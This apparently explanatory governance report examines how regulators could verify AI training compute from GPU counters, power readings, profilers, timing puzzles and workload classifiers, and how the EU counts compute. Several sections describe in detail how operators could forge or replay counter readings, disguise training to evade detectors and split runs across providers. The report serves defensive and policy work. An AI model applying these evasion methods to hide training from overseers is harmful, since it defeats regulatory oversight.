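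Results from real training were less consistent. The engineers compared OFU with the utilisation that training software had calculated for 608 jobs, which ran on between 8 and 5,888 H100s. The averages were 25.0 and 25.1 per cent, but the two figures for a typical job differed by 6.2 points, about a quarter of the average. They agreed better for the largest jobs, which are the ones a regulator would care about. The average difference was below 5 points in every group of jobs that used 768 chips or more.

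Some of the worst disagreements came from the software. For one job that trained a sparse model on 288 chips, the software reported 54 per cent utilisation, while the counters gave 26. Its formula assumed that parts of the model worked on wider data than they did, which inflated the number of operations about threefold. Another job used a mixture of layer types that the formula did not recognise. A developer who relied on such software could declare far too many operations in good faith.

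Pedersen and colleagues' data only partly support their conclusion that large gaps consistently traced back to mistakes in the software's formulas. After they corrected the formula for the 288-chip job, its calculated utilisation fell to 18 per cent, 7 points below the counter reading. When they left out all 82 jobs affected by the two mistakes, the correlation between the measures rose from 0.53 to 0.78, but the measures still differed by more than 10 points for one job in six. The researchers work for the company that makes the counters.

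One of their cases shows the difference between algorithmic and hardware operations. For a model that generates video, the software gave a utilisation of 26 per cent, while the counters gave 34 per cent. The developers had used recomputation, and the software's formula left out the repeated work. Including it raised the software's figure to 33 per cent.

The counters also supplied utilisation data that NVIDIA's own records mostly lacked. When the engineers reviewed a group of the company's clusters, only about 20 per cent of the workloads had software that reported utilisation. In a robotics project on 256 chips, a forgotten debugging setting had left the tensor cores idle for most of each training step, and removing it raised OFU 2.5-fold. Chip-hours would have been a poor substitute for the counters, because a usage log records an hour of chip time the same way before and after such a repair.

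*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a report on building verification into chips, lists power as a way to approximate the number of operations, alongside performance counters and scanning the code that the chip executes. But *Part-time Power Measurements* (2023) compared readings from NVIDIA's built-in sensor with an external meter and found that on the A100 and H100 the sensor sampled only about a quarter of the running time. The average reading may still be good for steady work, but when work comes in short bursts, the sensor can catch too many of the peaks or too few.

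The size of the error is not clear from the documentation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) notes that NVIDIA states an accuracy of plus or minus 5 per cent for power readings on Fermi and Kepler, two chip generations from the early 2010s. NVIDIA gives no accuracy figure for the A100's total energy counter.

### WAVE and the price of detail

A profiler could remove much of the guesswork, since it can separate number formats and show which kernel did the work. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026), presented at a computer architecture conference in March, describes WAVE, a system that uses profiler counts for oversight. The system examines inference, the use of a finished model, and relies on the link between a model's dimensions and the number of operations in each matrix multiplication.

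The paper's code and data, published as sept-usc's *Wave*, describe checks on a claimed model size. A customer who pays for a large model could use them to check that the provider is not running a smaller one. The researchers profiled models from the GPT-2, Llama and Qwen families on an H100 and two consumer chips. They set the claimed minimum at 75 per cent of a model's actual size, where the check should pass, and at 125 per cent, where it should fail. In a second set of tests, they checked a claimed maximum.

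Rahman and Tajdari report that WAVE reads 24 counters for each kernel and identifies inference workloads with 87 to 93 per cent accuracy. They describe the task as telling families of inference apart, which is hard to reconcile with the size checks in the published code. On either reading, the percentages measure how often WAVE identifies a workload correctly, not how accurately it counts operations, and a system could do well at either task and poorly at the other.

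The same paper puts WAVE's overhead at 1,200 to 5,300 per cent, so a profiled program takes 13 to 54 times as long. At those rates, a 90-day training run would take 3 to 13 years. The paper argues for a method with less overhead, and its figures are for inference, but their scale is plausible for this kind of tool. A chip can record only some kinds of event at once, so Nsight Compute normally runs each kernel several times to collect the rest.

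Profiling a whole run would slow it too much to be practical, but a verifier may need only a sample of steps, because training repeats nearly the same calculation at every step. Profiling one step in 10,000 would add only about half a per cent to the running time, even if each profiled step took 54 times as long as normal. The sample would show the number formats and the padding, and DCGM readings, which add little overhead, could cover the rest of the run. Pedersen and colleagues did something similar when they used a single profiler pass to correct five minutes of activity readings. The method works only if the unprofiled steps resemble the profiled ones, and an operator who chose which steps to profile could make the others different.

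Rahman and Tajdari's nine NVML signals are among the easiest to collect. They are enough to distinguish training from other work with high accuracy when nobody disguises the workload. But they don't include tensor activity or number formats, so they are a much weaker basis for counting operations.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) summarises what cloud providers currently collect. Providers know which machines a customer reserved and for how long, and they monitor network traffic and energy use to maintain their equipment. Only some record how heavily the chips' cores and memory are used. They do not collect the customer's code, data or training settings, because that would breach privacy.

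Detailed counters raise the same privacy problem, since a tool that can check a model's size from its kernels also reveals something about the model's design. Measures that protect a model can make these readings unavailable. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* describes trusted execution environments, which are sealed areas of a machine whose memory even the operating system can't read. It lists counters among the debugging features that are switched off inside them.

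## Why a reading is only as trustworthy as the machine that returns it

NVIDIA's engineers tested the company's counters on machines where nobody had a reason to change the results. A verifier can't assume the same of an operator, who may want a lower count and has several ways to produce one.

Suppose the tensor cores in a cluster were active 40 per cent of the time. If the counters return 42 per cent because they are slightly inaccurate, that is an error. If the operator has made them return 10 per cent, that is spoofing, a term that also covers falsifying the identity a device reports. An operator could instead leave the readings alone and arrange the training to look like other work, which is a disguised workload. Or it could just understate the total in its report to the regulator, which is misreporting.

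Calibration reduces errors, and an auditor who compares a declaration with the underlying records can find misreporting. Neither works well against spoofing, because it falsifies the records too. A small spoof can also pass for an error. Since NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for the A100's energy counter, a verifier who found the counter reading 5 per cent below an outside meter would struggle to tell whether the sensor was inaccurate or someone had altered the reading.

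### The route from the counter to the verifier

The case against relying on counters has three premises:

1. A reading reaches the verifier through firmware (the built-in software that runs a device), a driver and monitoring software.
2. The operator controls some or all of this software.
3. The operator may gain from a lower number.

If all three hold, an unprotected reading gives the verifier little more assurance than a declaration, since the operator could have chosen either number.

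A reading's route is easy to trace on NVIDIA's chips. Many contain a small extra processor that takes over start-up and management tasks, presumably including much of the sensor reading. This processor runs firmware files that come with the driver, according to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*. The rest of the driver runs on the server's main processor, according to an NVIDIA note quoted in Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git*. Monitoring tools such as NVML get their readings from the driver, and another program usually stores or forwards them.

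An operator can't easily replace NVIDIA's firmware with its own, because NVIDIA keeps the firmware closed and signs it. But whoever administers the server chooses its driver and monitoring software, and NVIDIA publishes the source code for the parts of the driver that run inside the operating system. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) state in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* that a server whose administrator has full rights over it can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

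Hardware counters lack defences against their own users because they were designed for debugging, and an engineer looking for a fault has no reason to deceive the tool. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, compares three ways of metering compute on a chip and judges reusing the existing counters to be the cheapest but the weakest against an adversary. Ansari would still use them for domestic regulation in the near term, where cloud providers cooperate.

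An operator may have a motive to under-report compute, since a count below a threshold can spare a developer legal duties. Many operators would never falsify a reading, but a verifier who can't tell which ones are honest has to discount all their readings.

Even readings that can be falsified give slightly more assurance than a self-reported total, because falsifying a stream of readings takes more deliberate work than writing a lower number in a report, and probably involves more people. Regulators don't yet have even this much assurance. Ansari finds that the EU's law, the former American order and Britain's voluntary scheme all depended on compute figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

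### A tenant in someone else's data centre

The argument is weakest for a developer that rents its chips. Rahman and Tajdari's software detects training from NVML readings. They assume that a tenant controls its own programs but not the server's underlying operating system, hypervisor (the software that divides a server among customers) or hardware.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) examines what a provider can see and how much of it a customer could falsify. Customers can fake much of the information about who they are, but they would find it highly difficult or impossible to alter the billing records of chips and hours. A customer could disguise its workload to change the provider's measurements of power use and network traffic, probably slowing the work, but the measurements would still be accurate for the workload that ran.

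Billing records can settle some cases without any counter. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days can execute at most

10,000 × 2,592,000 s × (9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

on 16-bit numbers, or about twice that on 8-bit numbers. Either figure is well below California's threshold of 10^26, whatever the counters show. The EU's threshold of 10^25 is within reach, however, so there the provider needs to know how heavily the customer used the chips. At 40 per cent of peak speed the total would be just over 10^25, and at 10 per cent it would be only 2.6 × 10^24.

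The tenant may control more of the route for this detail than Rahman and Tajdari assume. Google Cloud collects GPU readings through a program installed inside each virtual machine, the part of a server that a customer rents. Installing it requires administrator rights on that machine, which must also have its own GPU driver. AWS's *Collect NVIDIA GPU metrics* and Crusoe's *Virtual Machines Metrics* describe similar arrangements. The driver and the monitoring program therefore both run on a machine the customer administers. These services are meant to help customers manage their own machines, and a provider that used them to police customers would be relying on readings from software those customers administer.

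A provider can also check through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer in a server that lets the owner monitor and control it remotely. According to NVIDIA's *Redfish API*, this controller returns the average power of each GPU on H100 servers, and on the newer B200 servers it also returns a running total of each GPU's energy. The provider can keep the controller's password to itself. If the customer's software showed nearly idle chips while the controller showed them drawing close to their 700-watt limit, the provider would know that something was wrong, but not how many operations the chips had performed, because power is only a rough guide to arithmetic.

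For a tenant, the premise about control fails for chip-hours and power and partly holds for the detailed activity readings. The provider's limit also covers only its own chips, so it can't rule out that the tenant rented more elsewhere.

### A developer with its own data centre

A developer that owns its chips also owns the management controllers, the usage logs and the computers that store them. No outside company bills it for chip-hours. Rahman and Tajdari call such a developer a hardware operator and assume that it controls all the software and decides what runs when. NVIDIA's signed firmware is the only part of the measurement process that the developer doesn't fully control.

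Ansari expects a commercial company that wants to evade a rule to attack the software and leave the chips physically intact. Known techniques can counter much of this, including signed firmware and secure boot, in which a device checks the signature on its software before running it. The H100 already has some of these features, but NVIDIA designed them for clouds that many customers share. Genuine firmware also does not protect a reading after it passes to a driver that the operator controls. The chip itself would have to sign the reading to protect it there.

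The upper limit on compute calculated from chip-hours is less useful when the owner has many chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running at top speed on 16-bit numbers would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. After that, a verifier who knows only the number of chips can't rule out a run above the threshold, and has to rely on utilisation figures from the developer's own machines.

When an AI developer buys chips from NVIDIA, a separate company has designed the counters and signed the firmware. NVIDIA has interests of its own, such as keeping a large customer, but none of its legal duties depend on the developer's total compute. Some large developers, however, design their own chips. Google designs the TPU's counters, writes the software that reads them and runs the data centres, so no separate company is involved at any stage.

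A signature would not solve this by itself, because Google would also make the chip that signs. A verifier would need to inspect the design, or find a measurement that doesn't come from the chip. The problem is smaller when another developer rents TPUs from Google, because Google's interests then differ from its customer's.

### A state under a treaty

A state can do everything a chip's owner can. It can also order companies to cooperate, and it may have laboratories able to open a chip and alter its circuits. Ansari places states in the highest of three tiers of adversary, above companies and well-resourced non-state groups, but considers it economically implausible even for a state to alter thousands of chips one by one. The more serious danger is a compromised supply chain, where someone adds a hidden flaw during design, manufacture or packaging that ends up in every chip in the production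 run. This danger is greatest where a state's own companies design and make the chips, as in China, where Huawei designs AI chips and another Chinese company, SMIC, manufactures them.

Ansari concludes that the hardware does not need to be tamper-proof, as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and non-state groups and ensures that tampering by states leaves evidence inspectors can find later. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency's monitoring of declared nuclear material. This standard is reasonable for future chips with protected meters, but it offers little assurance about present ones, because a state that can change the readings in software does not need to open the chip and may leave no physical trace.

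### The guarantees that monitoring depends on

Rahman and Tajdari's software identified training very accurately in tests where every reading was genuine. They say that if the operator owns the hardware, their results depend on the operator being unable to switch off the readings, alter the values that the chip returns, or feed artificial readings to the monitor. Software alone can't prevent any of these, so they call for protection built into the hardware.

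The proposed design has three parts. The monitor would read the counters through a protected path, such as a sealed area at the boundary of the chip's firmware. A key held in the hardware would then sign each reading sent to the verifier, along with a fresh random number from the verifier, so that the operator could not substitute a genuine record of earlier, permitted work. Finally, the machine would check the monitoring software before running it, to stop the operator from installing a version that labels all work as permitted.

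Without the protected path, an adversary with sufficient rights over the software, in their words, "simply returns forged values". Their accuracy figures therefore can't be carried over to an ordinary data centre whose owner is under suspicion. The figures do show how useful protected readings would be, which is worth knowing before anyone pays to build the protection.

### Whether scale makes spoofing harder

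One objection is that false readings are hard to keep consistent. A busy chip draws more power and heats up, and its clock speed changes with both. A large training run uses thousands of chips working in step for months. Nine signals from 10,000 chips, read once a second for 90 days, produce about 700 billion values. A verifier could look for chips whose power and temperature don't match, or for neighbouring machines whose records conflict.

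This would catch careless spoofing. It would also make spoofing harder for an operator whose engineers need true readings to find faults, because the company would have to keep one set of records for itself and another for the verifier. But a computer can easily produce a large number of false values. Keeping them consistent doesn't take much skill either, because an operator could replay a genuine record of permitted work, which is why Rahman and Tajdari want protection against replay. A large number of chips does protect against physical tampering, as Ansari argues, because someone has to alter each one by hand.

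An incident in April 2024 supports the point about software. The company io.net rents out GPUs pooled from many owners, and it offered rewards to owners who connected their machines. Its chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, wrote that people had tried to connect about 1.8 million fake GPUs, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. They wanted to collect rewards for hardware they did not have. The company spent several days separating the real devices from the fake ones.

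The number of false devices that got in is uncertain. ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024), a report from a Chinese-language news site, says that active GPU connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000 after io.net tightened its security. Genuine machines whose owners had not restarted and updated their software also lost their connections, so the drop doesn't measure the number of fakes. Most of what is known comes from io.net, which was answering critics who doubted it had as many GPUs as it advertised.

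The cheats in this case faked the identity of devices rather than counts of operations, and they wanted a higher number rather than a lower one. The case still shows how easily people can add many fake devices when a network accepts what machines report about themselves. The company did block many of them, so consistency checks have some value, at least against crude fakes.

The objection is stronger when one of the signals comes from equipment outside the operator's control. Rahman and Tajdari compared NVML's power readings with those of a smart plug on a desktop computer with one GPU. For ordinary workloads, power at the wall rose by about 0.97 watts for every watt that NVML added, so the chip's own sensor was working properly. Some disguised workloads kept the main processor busy, which NVML could not detect. For these, the wall reading exceeded the GPU's reported power by 180 to 230 watts,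 compared with 68 to 80 watts for ordinary AI and scientific work.

Nobody falsified a reading in that test, but the same comparison should expose a large false power reading. It would be less useful against a small one, because the two measurements typically disagreed by 38 watts even for ordinary work, after the researchers allowed for the computer's fixed consumption. An outside sensor can also depend on the operator's honesty. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, found that if the operator secretly trains a model while the verifier records what declared work looks like, the monitor can later miss hidden training.

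### Testing a chip without trusting its counters

Monfared and colleagues ask whether an outsider can infer how busy a chip is without using its counters, by giving it work and timing the answer. They distinguish four settings by what the verifier can trust.

| What the verifier can trust | What stays in doubt |
|---|---|
| Neither the server nor the GPU | Everything the machine returns |
| A sealed area on the server's main processor | Whether the GPU behaves as it should |
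| A secure channel between server and GPU, supplied by the chip's maker | Control of the firmware, and how the GPU's capacity was used |
| The server, but not the GPU | The GPU's own behaviour |

They focus on the case where there is no trust, which fits a state or a company with its own chips. They doubt that sealed areas would hold against a determined owner, since researchers have broken several of them and NVIDIA does not intend its version to withstand advanced physical attacks.

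Each of their tests begins with a puzzle that contains a fresh random number, so the operator can't prepare the answer in advance. The GPU solves the puzzle, and the verifier checks both the answer and the time it took. Other work on the same chip competes for its circuits and delays the answer. Different puzzles load different parts of the chip:

- A search puzzle requires many parallel guesses and a good deal of memory.
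- A delay puzzle consists of steps that the chip must do one after another, which makes the solving time much more predictable.
- A matrix puzzle uses the tensor cores.

In the matrix puzzle, the chip multiplies two tables, each with 32,768 rows and columns. This takes 2 × 32,768^3 ≈ 7 × 10^13 operations, or about 0.07 seconds at an H100's top speed. To check the answer, the verifier multiplies the tables by random columns of numbers and compares the results, which exposes a wrong answer with high probability. Five rounds of this check take about 2,000 times fewer operations than the original multiplication.

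The researchers ran the search and delay puzzles on a T4, an older and smaller NVIDIA chip, and the matrix puzzle on an H100. Answers took longer when a language model was running on the same chip, and larger models generally caused longer delays.

In a fourth test, the verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a result that depends on it. If the operator has moved the data to the server's ordinary memory to make room for something else, the answer arrives more than 350 milliseconds late. The delay revealed a language model with 72 billion parameters, which did not fit beside the data. This test occupies most of the chip's memory, but it uses little power and hardly slows other work, whereas the puzzles that run continuously take power and speed from the chip's other work.

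The results are better evidence that a chip is free than that it is busy. A quick, correct answer means that a suitable chip had spare capacity at that moment, but it doesn't prove which chip, because the method permits another GPU of the same model to do the work. A slow answer could mean that the chip was training a model or serving customers, or that the operator waited before replying. In the experiments, the chips' competing work was inference, or running finished models, so the results don't show whether delays could distinguish training from inference.

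None of the probes counts operations. Running puzzles continuously could in principle limit the total, though the researchers did not test this. If puzzles had to occupy half of the tensor-core capacity of 10,000 H100s for 30 days, at most about 1.3 × 10^25 operations on 16-bit numbers would be left for other work, but the cluster would lose half of its output. The memory test gives no such limit, because a model that fits in the remaining 20 gigabytes of an 80-gigabyte H100 can still keep the tensor cores busy.

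Monfared and colleagues offer the probes as statistical evidence, not as proof, that a chip did particular work. They set no formal threshold for a suspicious delay and give no rates of false alarms or missed cases, so a regulator could not yet base a penalty on a probe's result. A probe also reaches only the chips that the operator connects to it, so its results don't help the verifier detect a cluster it has never heard of.

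## When the readings are true but the work is disguised

Even if a verifier had the protected readings that Rahman and Tajdari call for, so that every value came from the chip unaltered, the operator could still disguise its workload. To enforce a compute threshold, the verifier would have to find out both whether a chip was training a model and how many operations it executed, because operations that serve customers don't count towards the threshold. To enforce a ban on all training, it would only have to find out whether the chip was training a model.

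### Recognising training from nine signals

Rahman and Tajdari collected readings from 1,404 runs, totaling about 117 GPU-hours, on nine types of NVIDIA GPU ranging from a laptop chip to the B200. Of these runs, 867 trained a model, 352 used finished models, and 185 did other work such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. They disguised the training in 421 of the 867 training runs.

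Their software reads the nine signals once a second and divides them into 30-second windows that start every 15 seconds. For each window it calculates 166 features, such as average power, growth in memory use and how regularly the power rises and falls. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, then estimates the probability that the window came from training.

In the version meant for real use, one random forest separates AI from other work and another separates training from inference. The second doesn't use absolute levels of power, memory or clock speed, so an operator gains little by making a training chip match the typical levels of one running inference.

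The software needs patterns over time because a snapshot can't reliably distinguish training from other work. The researchers tried 286 non-training set-ups on an H100, and 101 had a ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic within the range for training. Some models that were only reading a prompt matched training almost exactly. Scher and Thiergart consider number formats unreliable for identifying training, since some developers also train large models with 8-bit numbers.

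Across the whole collection, the software correctly classified 98.2 per cent of windows from runs it had not been fitted to. When the researchers fitted it to eight chip models and tested it on the ninth, its accuracy was at least 99.4 per cent, whichever model they left out.

### Five rounds of disguise

The 98.2 per cent includes disguises of the same kinds as those used to fit the software. A regulator also has to worry about kinds that nobody has catalogued. Rahman and Tajdari therefore used leave-one-strategy-out testing. They sorted their disguises into 20 families, fitted the software to honest work and 19 of the families, and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each family.

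The researchers built the collection in five rounds. In each round, they designed disguises to exploit the current software's weaknesses, then retrained the software on examples of them.

| Round | Kind of disguise | Detected by the previous software | Detected with that family left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how heavily the chip works | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using little memory, or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
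| 3 | Making training resemble inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combining several disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Spreading disguised training over chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the software | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the software had examples of a disguise, it detected that disguise every time. For families of disguise it had not seen, detection averaged 95.2 per cent over the first four rounds and 92.2 per cent over all five. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) reports an average of 98.2 per cent for unseen disguises, but that figure is for the whole collection.

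The range of 43 to 87 per cent for the fifth round comes from two families, both of which mix training with a lot of inference. The software detected 87 per cent of the disguised work when the operator trained the full model, and 43 per cent when the operator used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. Gargiulo and Kulp found the same weakness with a probe that measures electrical current outside the chip. LoRA adjusts an existing model, so this weakness matters less for a threshold of 10^26 operations than for the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 on post-training.

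Evaders did not always need inside knowledge. When the researchers left out training at low utilisation, a simple disguise from the first round, detection was only 59 per cent.

Leaving out one family is also a fairly easy test, because many of the families are related. For example, the disguises for several GPUs adapt ideas from the third round, so the software had already been given similar examples. The table's third column may better show what happens when someone tries something really new, although the early software had few examples to work from.

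In the fifth round, the evader could examine the previous classifier in detail, and up to 94 per cent of the disguised work escaped it. Rahman and Tajdari compare this to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator. But they have released their classifier, so a regulator that used the public version would give every operator the same advantage.

A verifier that keeps the readings can analyse them again years later with better software, so an operator needs a disguise that will also defeat methods nobody has invented yet.

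### What a disguise costs

Rahman and Tajdari argue that physics gives the monitor an advantage. Training on a token takes roughly three times the work and energy of processing it, because training adds a backward pass. An operator can spread this energy over a longer time or train less, but can't update the model without the extra work.

Energy use alone doesn't identify training. A chip that trains on a million tokens uses about as much energy as one that processes three million tokens for customers, and the monitor has no count of the tokens. The physical demands of training help mainly by slowing down an operator that hides it, because mixing in other work leaves each chip doing less training.

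Gargiulo and Kulp found that four disguises reduced training speed on an H200 by 28 to 69 per cent. At the upper end, a run needs about 3.3 times as much chip-time. That would raise Heim and Koessler's estimate for 10^26 operations from $70 million to about $230 million, or stretch a 90-day run to nearly ten months on the same chips. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested disguises against a different detector in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* and found that the best ones required 93 to 267 per cent more compute to train a small model equally well.

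Rahman and Tajdari call such costs unviable at frontier scale, but they didn't measure the costs of their own disguises. A delay of several months would hurt a company in a close race. But a state or a very rich developer could afford the money, and a company with many customers could mix real inference in with its training, so it would keep earning revenue from its chips while it trained more slowly.

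Their results for several GPUs are more reassuring, since no one trains a frontier model on a single chip. The software detected at least 99.6 per cent of this work, even when the particular disguise was new to it. The researchers credit this partly to traffic over NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs in a server. None of their nine signals measures that traffic, so the software was more likely responding to side effects of the traffic, such as brief drops in power. Their largest machine had eight GPUs, and they did not test training across many servers or disguises written at the level of individual kernels.

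### False alarms at scale

The software also labelled 3.06 per cent of the windows without training as training. For a million such windows, that makes

1,000,000 × 0.0306 = 30,600 false alarms.

A cluster of 10,000 GPUs produces a million windows every 25 minutes, or 57.6 million a day. If all the work that day were permitted, about 1.8 million of those windows would be false alarms. Many would be repeats, because each window overlaps the next by half, but no inspectorate could follow up even a small fraction of them.

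The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common training is. In Rahman and Tajdari's tests, 97.4 per cent of alarms were correct, but their published rates imply that slightly more than half of the windows came from training. If only 1 per cent of a cloud provider's windows came from training, then out of a million windows the software would correctly flag about 9,900 of the 10,000 with training and wrongly flag about 30,300 of the others, so only about one alarm in four would be correct.

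A verifier can require a higher probability before raising an alarm, but it will then miss more training. It can also wait for several suspicious windows, but a job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. Three false alarms in a row are therefore likely to be more common than the roughly three in 100,000 expected if errors were independent.

Combining windows still helps. Kimpson monitored one GPU with an external probe and raised an alarm only when three of five successive windows looked suspicious, which gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. The monitor could compare its readings with recordings of the permitted work. In a simulation of a whole data centre, Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows from a full day. This kept false alarms to about 0.15 per cent of honest runs and caught 87 per cent of the runs with the most effective disguise.

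The same reasoning suggests that 43 per cent detection is less bad than it sounds, because over a long run a chip that triggers alarms in 43 per cent of windows would stand out from chips doing honest work, which trigger them in 3 per cent. But the 43 per cent is an average over three variants, and if the software nearly always missed one of them, watching for longer would not help much with that one. In the data-centre simulation, some of the runs that went undetected for the day would have escaped that test however long it continued.

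False-alarm rates can also change when a verifier applies a classifier to new workloads. Kimpson tested two versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on new recordings from the same type of chip. One flagged every window in which a model was genuinely processing prompts. The other flagged few of those windows but completely missed a hidden training run.

### Honest training that looks like inference

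Reinforcement learning is hard for a classifier to recognise even when nobody is hiding anything, because the model spends much of its training generating attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites measurements in which generation took from about 70 to over 90 per cent of the time in each training step. In the survey's own smaller test, it took 49 to 58 per cent. Generation probably accounts for a smaller share of the operations than of the time, since chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

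A chip that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning shows every physical sign of inference. Software that labels the activity as inference describes it correctly, but California's law includes reinforcement learning in the total. Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement-learning runs among their experiments, so their accuracy figures don't show how the software would handle it.

Other signs of training have related weaknesses. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, an essay on an online forum, points out that reinforcement learning needs little communication between servers, so limiting communication might not slow it much. Scher and Thiergart suggest checking whether a model's weights change in memory, which is closer to the definition of training. They think this might be feasible within three years. This method would detect the weight updates but not the generation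 of outputs that precedes them.

### Estimating how many operations ran

Even a perfect classifier would not give a number of operations. In 2026, a researcher tried to estimate that number on a workstation with two V100s, an NVIDIA data-centre chip from 2017, without seeing the code that was running. The estimate used the chips' reported power, the share of time their memory was active and the traffic between them. In simplified form, the calculation was

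operations ≈ (energy above idle − energy for moving data − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation.

The energy values in this formula came from calibration runs with a known number of operations. The researcher had first tried the method on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small single-board computer, where the average error over 21 training set-ups was 4.5 per cent. Even there, 59 per cent of the random splits into calibration and test runs had at least one test run with an error above 10 per cent.

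The two-GPU experiment covered 88 set-ups that differed in the model's size and shape, the length of the text and the amount of data per step. The researcher calibrated on two-thirds of them, tested on the rest, and repeated this 200 times with different random splits. The correct value was the number of algorithmic operations, which a software tool calculated from the matrix sizes.

The formula had a median error of 15.1 per cent when it used all three signals (power, memory and traffic), and 12.9 per cent when it used power alone. A small neural network that used all three signals did best, with a median error of 10.4 per cent, but its error was larger than that for half of the set-ups.

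The researcher then tried to disguise the work without altering the readings, using up to twice the normal GPU-hours. Capping the chips' power had little effect. Unusually large batches and unusual arrangements of the attention step worked better. The strongest disguise raised the median error to about 25 per cent. In the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent too low, which would make a run of 10^26 operations appear as 5.9 × 10^25.

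The neural network was the most accurate estimator on honest work and also the easiest to mislead. A likely reason is that it relied on relationships that held only among ordinary set-ups. A verifier who chose an estimator by its accuracy on honest work would have picked the one most vulnerable to an evader.

The success of large batches is consistent with a separate measurement on a server with eight H100s. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (2024), larger batches cut the total energy for training an image classifier to a quarter. If both runs processed the same number of images, the energy per operation also fell to about a quarter, a far larger change than any error in the two-GPU test.

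### From two chips to a large cluster

The experiment shows that a rough estimate is possible without access to the code, but its error rates probably don't apply to a modern cluster. Every run used 16-bit numbers, whereas newer chips also offer 8-bit and 4-bit formats that change the energy per operation. The models trained on random tokens, so the experiment doesn't show whether the disguised set-ups would have produced a useful model. The same person designed the estimator and the attacks. A real evader might know less about the estimator but could have a team of engineers and months to prepare, so 41 per cent is not an upper limit.

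Measuring more chips would not necessarily improve the estimate. Random errors tend to cancel when a verifier adds up estimates for thousands of chips. But nearly all the chips in a large training run do the same kind of work, so an estimator that is 20 per cent too low for that work will be about 20 per cent too low for the whole cluster. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* also concludes that power measurements alone limit hidden computation only weakly.

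A verifier with trustworthy chip readings would do better to start from tensor activity. Pedersen and colleagues got close estimates from it in controlled tests, though nobody was trying to mislead them. Padding and repeated work raise this reading, so they don't help an operator who wants a low count. Shorter number formats could help that operator, because the reading doesn't show which format a run used. The verifier could assume the fastest format the chip supports, but on an H100 that would double the count for a run that used 16-bit numbers.

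The verifier also has to decide which operations belong to the same run. In the two-GPU experiment, pauses in the work led the monitoring software to record one training run as four jobs, each with a smaller total. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that an operator could divide its work among several data centres or cloud providers. Each provider might then recognise the training and count its own part correctly without seeing a total above the threshold. Scher and Thiergart therefore advise a verifier to assume that cloud customers who appear unrelated may be working for the same actor.

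## What developers declare, and what outsiders can learn from it

The laws on frontier AI do not require developers to send regulators routine readings from their chips. The EU asks developers for a training compute figure that they calculate themselves, and California doesn't ask for one. The public has to rely on what developers choose to publish, which rarely includes training compute for the leading models.

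### The European notification

A company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market has to notify the European Commission within two weeks after the model passes 10^25 operations or it becomes known that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission asks for a first estimate before the main training run starts, since a company has to set aside chips for the run by then. If the estimate is above the threshold, the company notifies the Commission at once. If it is below, the company must keep track of the model's compute for the rest of the model's life, because later training can raise the total above the threshold.

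The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25, and describe how the company reached it, including any approximations. The guidelines do not list chip logs or billing records among its contents. A company that admits to crossing the threshold has no obvious reason to exaggerate, so the absence of these records matters less than it may seem. The doubt is about companies that stay silent, which send the Commission nothing to check.

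A company can accept that its model is above the threshold and still argue that the model poses no systemic risk. It then bears the burden of proof, and its duties apply while the Commission decides. The guidelines strongly advise such a company to supply the number of parameters and training examples, which would let the Commission roughly recalculate the estimate. For other companies, the Commission can get similar details from the technical documentation that Annex XI of the AI Act requires, including the model's size, the computing resources used and the training time.

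### What the EU number includes

Which operations belong in the total is less uncertain in the EU than elsewhere, because the European Commission has an annex on the subject. Under its general rule, companies should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Activity | In the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Any training that directly updates the parameters | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is not public | Yes, including discarded samples |
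| Training earlier weights that the developer merges or builds on | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not required |
| Evaluations and other purely diagnostic tests | Not required |
| Exploratory research, and data experiments that fail | Not required |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | Not required |
| Training a reward model | Not required |
| Recomputation to save memory | Not required |

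If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the operations for all 100. The annex does not mention the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, but the general rule appears to cover them. The exemption for teachers matters a great deal for distilled models such as Gemma 3, where it removes the largest of the three totals, the one that included the teacher's own training.

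The exemption for recomputation suggests that the Commission wants developers to count algorithmic operations. But the annex says only that these items "need not be included", so a developer may include them. Two honest companies with identical runs could report figures a third apart.

### Two methods and a permitted error

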